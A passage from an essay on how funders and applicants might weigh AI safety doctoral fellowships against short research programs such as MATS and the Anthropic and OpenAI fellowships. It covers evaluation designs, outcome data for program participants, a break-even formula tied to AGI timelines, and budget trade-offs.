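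Afterwards, the funder would ask both groups the same few questions about their funding, research topic, supervisor and employer every year or two. It would need to get their permission when they applied. Bartolone and colleagues had trouble finding fellows from earlier classes. Their response rate was 85 percent for the most recent classes and 70 percent for the earliest, and they recommended that NSF require fellows to keep their contact details up to date. Public web pages could fill many of the gaps. The people classifying the jobs and papers should not know who had won a fellowship.

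The funder could also test the questionnaire against what happened to the finalists who lost. If 70 percent of them had predicted they would leave safety research without the award, but only 30 percent did, the funder would know to discount similar predictions by the winners.

Small classes are the main obstacle. Suppose a study compares n fellows with n unsuccessful finalists, and about half of each group works on safety. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on that share at the usual 5 percent significance level, the effect must be at least about 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ n).

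| Fellows compared with as many finalists | Smallest effect the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 percentage points |
| 41 (all of Open Philanthropy's) | 31 points |
| 83 (all three programs) | 22 points |
| 392 | 10 points |

Even a perfect study of Open Philanthropy's whole program would therefore probably miss an effect of one career in five. Following four unsuccessful finalists for every fellow would lower the threshold for 41 fellows from 31 points to 24. Combining the three programs would lower it further, but their awards differed so much that the average might not describe any of them. Topics and supervisors may be better outcomes to measure than careers, since an award probably changes them more often and the changes can be seen within a year or two.

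Coefficient Giving could run a version of this study now. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications for its first four classes, and the people who applied in 2018 have had eight years to build careers. If the reviewers' notes survive, staff could identify a few hundred of the strongest unsuccessful applicants, look up where they work, and publish only the totals to protect their privacy. That would take a few weeks of one person's time and cost much less than a single fellowship.

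## Choosing between a funded doctorate and a shorter program

While doctoral funders were cutting back on stipends, short research programs were growing quickly. MATS and Anthropic have together taken on more than 800 people for placements of ten weeks to four months, about ten times the number of doctoral fellows. OpenAI started a similar program in September. Applicants and funders both have to judge whether a PhD would improve a researcher's later work enough to justify the delay, and funders also have to compare the costs of the two options.

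### What a doctorate is good for

Adam Gleave, the 2022 Open Philanthropy fellow who now runs FAR AI, argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD, though not most of them. He was thinking of future research leads, who come up with ideas, choose among them and decide what to do when the results arrive. He considers research leads one of the field's main shortages and thinks it takes about five years to become one. An engineer on a good team learns to build and run experiments faster than a PhD student does, and many jobs in communications or operations make little use of a doctorate.

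Gleave's reasoning depends on how often a beginner gets feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone might test only ten ideas in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who proposes one every week, and tries to predict the mentor's response, gets far more practice at judging research. Postdocs and older students can help in the same way. He also values the security of three to five years' funding, which he thinks is enough time to try at least two ambitious research agendas.

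Gleave finds the usual alternatives to a doctorate weaker for this purpose. Independent researchers can choose their topics but usually have no mentor, while employees often have a mentor but work on their manager's ideas. A short research program provides good mentors, but it lasts 12 weeks, half the time he allows for testing one idea.

One reader replied that many PhDs teach bad habits, such as writing to sound clever and treating ideas as private property, and that some even encourage fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD with a supervisor who taught such habits. Gleave agreed that applicants should avoid such groups and should question a professor's current students before accepting a place. But he thought even an ordinary PhD teaches people to compare a method with a simple baseline, repeat experiments with different random starting points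 and report the uncertainty. He often finds these steps missing from safety research by people without that training.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a similar complaint from some academic language researchers, who are frustrated that newcomers studying the inner workings of models ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. A PhD makes these mistakes less likely, but Gleave admits that it does little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety. They have to learn that from safety researchers, who may not work in their department.

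### The case against, and the replies

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an essay by a safety researcher who started a doctorate in Germany and quit, argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world. Safety researchers usually want a company to adopt their method or an official to act on their findings, but academics rarely hear which problems are urgent inside the companies. Academics may invent a problem, persuade themselves that it is important and spend years on it.

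The essay makes an exception for fundamental research, which other people may build on much later. Phillip Isola, who supervises AI students at MIT, gives a broader reply in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He tells his students that they may have more influence by working in public than by working in secret at a frontier lab. Labs do restrict what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Lab researchers may therefore know more about the important problems but be less free to discuss them publicly.

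Universities also have much less computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, and Gleave himself told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". The former student in Germany regularly gave up on ideas for lack of computing power. When a reader asked how much this mattered, the author called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can test an idea on a small model and hope someone with a larger budget will test it on a large one. They can also build benchmarks, look for ways to make existing models misbehave, or study how small models work inside.

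Joining a short program only partly solves this, because participants get money for experiments and advice from people who know the unreleased models, but not access to the models themselves. Anthropic says participants in its program mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, and OpenAI gives its participants no access to internal systems.

The essay also describes its author's PhD as lonely. Students may work for months without good news, meet their supervisor once a week and then lose the credit because another group publishes first. Gleave accepts that many PhD students have poor mental health, but he thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research and would continue if they worked independently. He enjoyed his own doctorate. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, suggests that students in an unhelpful department visit another group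 or work from a safety office in a city such as London or Berkeley. This is easier for a fellow with a travel budget than for a student who must teach every week.

A PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, but students can leave early. The 2024 post gives the option to leave as one of its main arguments for applying, and the essay against PhDs agrees. Its writer planned before starting to reconsider the decision later, and thinks that many more students should quit. The post warns that leaving may upset a supervisor and harm the wider safety community, presumably because professors would hesitate to take students who seemed likely to leave.

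Open Philanthropy and FLI jointly funded Johannes Treutlein in 2022. He took part in MATS that summer, then started a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. By 2024 he was at Anthropic, testing its alignment methods, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which does not say whether he finished the degree. He was "not checked" in the tally of fellows' jobs above. Adding him raises the number of fellows known to have left their PhDs for jobs from 16 to 17. Ten of the 17 work on safety, and seven are at frontier labs.

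How much a doctorate helps a job applicant depends on the employer. The essay against PhDs points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Government agencies tend to care more about credentials, and anyone who wants to be a professor needs a PhD. For some foreigners, studying in the United States is one of the easier ways to get permission to work there.

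The same essay argues that taking a PhD place can add a safety researcher to the field when taking a job would not. A safety organization that loses one candidate will probably hire someone else who cares about safety, but a university may give the place to someone who would have worked on something else.

### What the short programs offer

The table gives the latest terms and results that each program has published.

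| Program | Length | Living costs | Computing | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical research | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Over 65% have published; over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
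| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | Credits for using OpenAI's models, and other support | None yet |

MATS participants can apply for another six to twelve months, at $7,680 a month. MATS says more than 80 percent of those who apply get the extension, so many people spend closer to a year in the program than three months. For the main program's summer 2026 round, about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants received offers. That is 5.5 percent, close to the share that CAIF chose for its 2026 class.

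Anthropic's fellowship pays a little more than $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, which is more than FLI pays in living stipends in a year and a half. But participants give up some independence. Anthropic says its researchers pitch project ideas, and each participant chooses one and shapes it with a mentor. This may suit someone who wants to learn to run an experiment well, but it gives less practice at finding a problem worth studying.

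Applicants should also check which track they are joining. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists five tracks for January 2027, including one on machine learning systems and performance and one on reinforcement learning, neither of which has "safety" in its title.

OpenAI (2026) announced its program in April as a pilot running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Participants can work in Berkeley or remotely, and must produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) says the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February. Applicants who hope the placement will lead to a permanent safety job may want to ask which teams are hiring.

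### Where participants go afterwards

MATS reported on the people who took its extension between April and July 2024. About five months later, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, 22 percent were pursuing a PhD and 17 percent had found no work. The first two groups may overlap. Most participants had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did.

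Only 18 of the 36 participants answered that survey, so the 61 percent represents 11 people. The share among all 36 could have been anywhere from 31 to 81 percent, depending on what the other 18 were doing.

The newer figures cover far more people. In 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had finished before that year were working in AI safety or security. The latest figure, for those who finished before 2026, is 75 percent. Jobs may not have kept up with the number of alumni, or the newest alumni may just have been still looking for work. Anthropic's reported publication rate has also fallen, from over 80 percent to over 65 percent, but the figures may not be comparable. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* attributes the higher figure to a single early cohort, and people in recent cohorts have had less time to publish.

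In the best independent check, an analyst reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine late-stage AI safety and governance programs, including 218 from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI and 84 from the ERA Fellowship. About 80 percent still seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The analyst produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment, and presented it only as a rough indication.

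People who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety program on LinkedIn, which probably makes the result too high. The analyst estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. If they cover half, and 80 percent of those alumni work on safety, the share among all alumni could be from 40 to 90 percent. If they cover only a third, it could be as low as 27 percent.

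The dataset is more informative about how people combine programs. Of the 647, 139 (21 percent) had done at least one other program, and 72 did one afterwards. Some may have wanted a different mentor or subject, while others may have needed a few more months of income because they couldn't find a job. Either way, counting placements overstates how many new people the programs bring into the field.

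When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, the 123 respondents most often said they had gained research or technical skill (32), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). According to an analysis of the survey, successful alumni were more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that part of the benefit is help in competing for the next position. That help is valuable to the participant, but less so to a funder if an equally good candidate would otherwise have got the job.

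MATS's 75 percent is higher than the share of doctoral fellows in known jobs who work on safety (ten of 17), but this does not show that short programs are more effective. MATS also counts security work and recruits people who already want to enter the field, whereas Open Philanthropy accepted students from all of AI. Neither figure shows what people would have done without the programs.

Many people do both a doctorate and a shorter program. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 class of doctoral fellows includes Jennifer Za Nzambi and Akash Agrawal, who were at MATS when they were named, and Aashiq Muhamed, a PhD student who has been through MATS twice. A short program can provide the research experience and recommendation letter that a PhD application needs, and can show applicants whether they like research before they commit to years of it.

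### How long a doctorate takes to pay off

A simple calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Let H be the number of years, counted from the start of the PhD, in which human research on AI safety will still matter. The unit of value is one year's work by someone who has finished a six-month program. Let m be how many times as valuable a year's work becomes after a five-year PhD, and f the value of a year's research during the PhD. If H is at least five, the PhD comes out ahead when

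m(H − 5) + 5f ≥ H − 0.5

The left side is the value of the work done after and during the PhD. The right side is the work of someone who spends half a year in the short program and the rest of the time on research. Solving for H gives the break-even point:

H = (5m − 5f − 0.5) ÷ (m − 1)

| Value of a year's work after the PhD (m) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 22.5 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
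| 1.5 | 12 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 years | 7 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 | 6.8 years | 6 years | 5.3 years |

If a PhD student's research is worth half as much as a program graduate's, the PhD route catches up in total research value after six years when the degree triples the value of later work, and after nine when it raises that value by half. This calculation slightly favors the PhD because it counts the short program's six months as worth nothing. If those months also count at half, the nine years become nine and a half.

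Nobody has measured m. One of Gleave's readers thought a PhD could plausibly triple the quality of someone's research, because a few excellent projects tend to be worth far more than many average ones. That is possible for a student with an excellent supervisor, but much less likely for someone who already has good research judgment or who spends the five years on small improvements that are easy to publish.

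The evidence on f is better. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, written in 2023 by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argues against assuming that students produce nothing until they graduate. It gives the example of Collin Burns, who was in the second year of his PhD when he published his work on finding what language models represent as true. But a student on an unrelated robotics grant might have an f close to zero.

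A fellowship can make the most difference by raising f. If it frees a student from teaching and unrelated projects, raising f from 0.2 to 0.5, the break-even point falls from twelve years to nine when m is 1.5.

Forecasts of H differ widely. The commentator Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, told young researchers in June that AGI might be less than three years away. The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports his warning that a single prompt to a new model could soon surpass two years of a researcher's work. He no longer considers the path from PhD to postdoc to tenure a safe plan, and advises people to choose problems where more powerful AI will help them.

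Isola expects people to keep a role in research. He thinks society will want experts who understand each part of what AI is doing, even if it becomes smarter than people. He also tells students that next year's AI may depend on the work they do this year. If he is right, H could be much longer than the time until AI can do research by itself. A five-year PhD started in autumn 2027 would end in 2032, after the dates that Zvi and Sohl-Dickstein raise but perhaps early in the period Isola has in mind.

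The 80,000 Hours adviser argued that applicants should consider the whole range of possible arrival dates for AGI rather than pick one, and gave an example using a public forecast from early 2023. The forecasters put a 41 percent chance on AGI arriving more than six years later and a 9 percent chance on it already existing. Excluding the latter case, a six-year delay would preserve 41/91, or 45 percent, of the value of a career. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

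The same reasoning applies to the formula. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that human research will matter for only three more years, and a one-in-four chance that it will matter for fifteen. If m is 1.5 and f is 0.5, the PhD student produces 1.5 units in the short case and the program graduate produces 2.5. In the long case, the student produces 17.5 and the graduate 14.5. Choosing the PhD therefore carries a three-in-four chance of producing one unit less and a one-in-four chance of producing three units more, so the two choices have the same expected output even though the short case is far more likely.

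That result assumes that a year of safety work is equally valuable in both cases. If powerful AI is only three years away, work done before it arrives may matter much more. If that work counts three times as much, the PhD breaks even only when the long case has a one in two chance. A reader of the 80,000 Hours adviser's post raised a related objection, that forecasts now put powerful AI close enough that fewer people should be doing PhDs, however much personal fit matters.

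The option to leave early reduces the risk of starting a PhD. With f at 0.5, a student who quits after two years, having learned nothing that improves later work, is only half a year's work behind someone who chose the short program. Quitting after four years would leave the student a year and a half behind. A student who expects rapid progress in AI could therefore start a PhD and plan to review the decision after two years. Funders can make this easier by promising not to reclaim stipends already paid.

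Applicants can also postpone the choice. American PhD programs typically have December deadlines for courses that begin the following autumn. The 2024 post estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 per university. Someone could apply now, spend part of 2027 in a short program if one accepts them, and then decide whether to take up the PhD place. By then they would know more about AI's progress and about how much they like research.

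### Spending one budget

A short program costs a funder much less per person. At the MATS rates for winter 2027, 12 weeks of technical research costs up to about $62,000 in stipend and computing, plus housing, meals, travel and staff. Open Philanthropy's average of about $215,000 per doctoral fellow would pay for perhaps three places. If a doctoral fellowship has a one-in-five chance of changing a career, three short placements would match it if each had a one-in-fifteen chance.

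This comparison leaves out the supply of mentors. MATS has about 100 mentors for a round of about 120 participants, and many of them have full-time jobs at frontier labs or nonprofits. A funder can't double the number of places just by doubling its spending on stipends. If experienced supervisors are scarce, training a few more may be worth the longer wait, and Gleave argues that a PhD is the usual way to train them. If safety organizations mainly need people to run experiments this year, the money would be better spent on a short program.

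Funders can also pay for only the PhD costs that the university doesn't cover. Many students already have tuition and a basic stipend but lack computing power and time away from teaching. CAIF now offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, which is less than half of what a technical MATS participant can spend on computing in a month. These students might benefit more from a larger research budget than from a second stipend.

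Funders could also offer doctoral funding to people who have just finished a short program. Their mentors have watched them do research for months, which is better evidence than a two-page proposal. But a funder that recruited only this way would miss capable students who had never heard of MATS or couldn't leave home for three months. It would also choose more people with the same mentors and ideas. Reserving some fellowships for students new to AI safety would limit that problem, as long as the reviewers included academics from outside the field.
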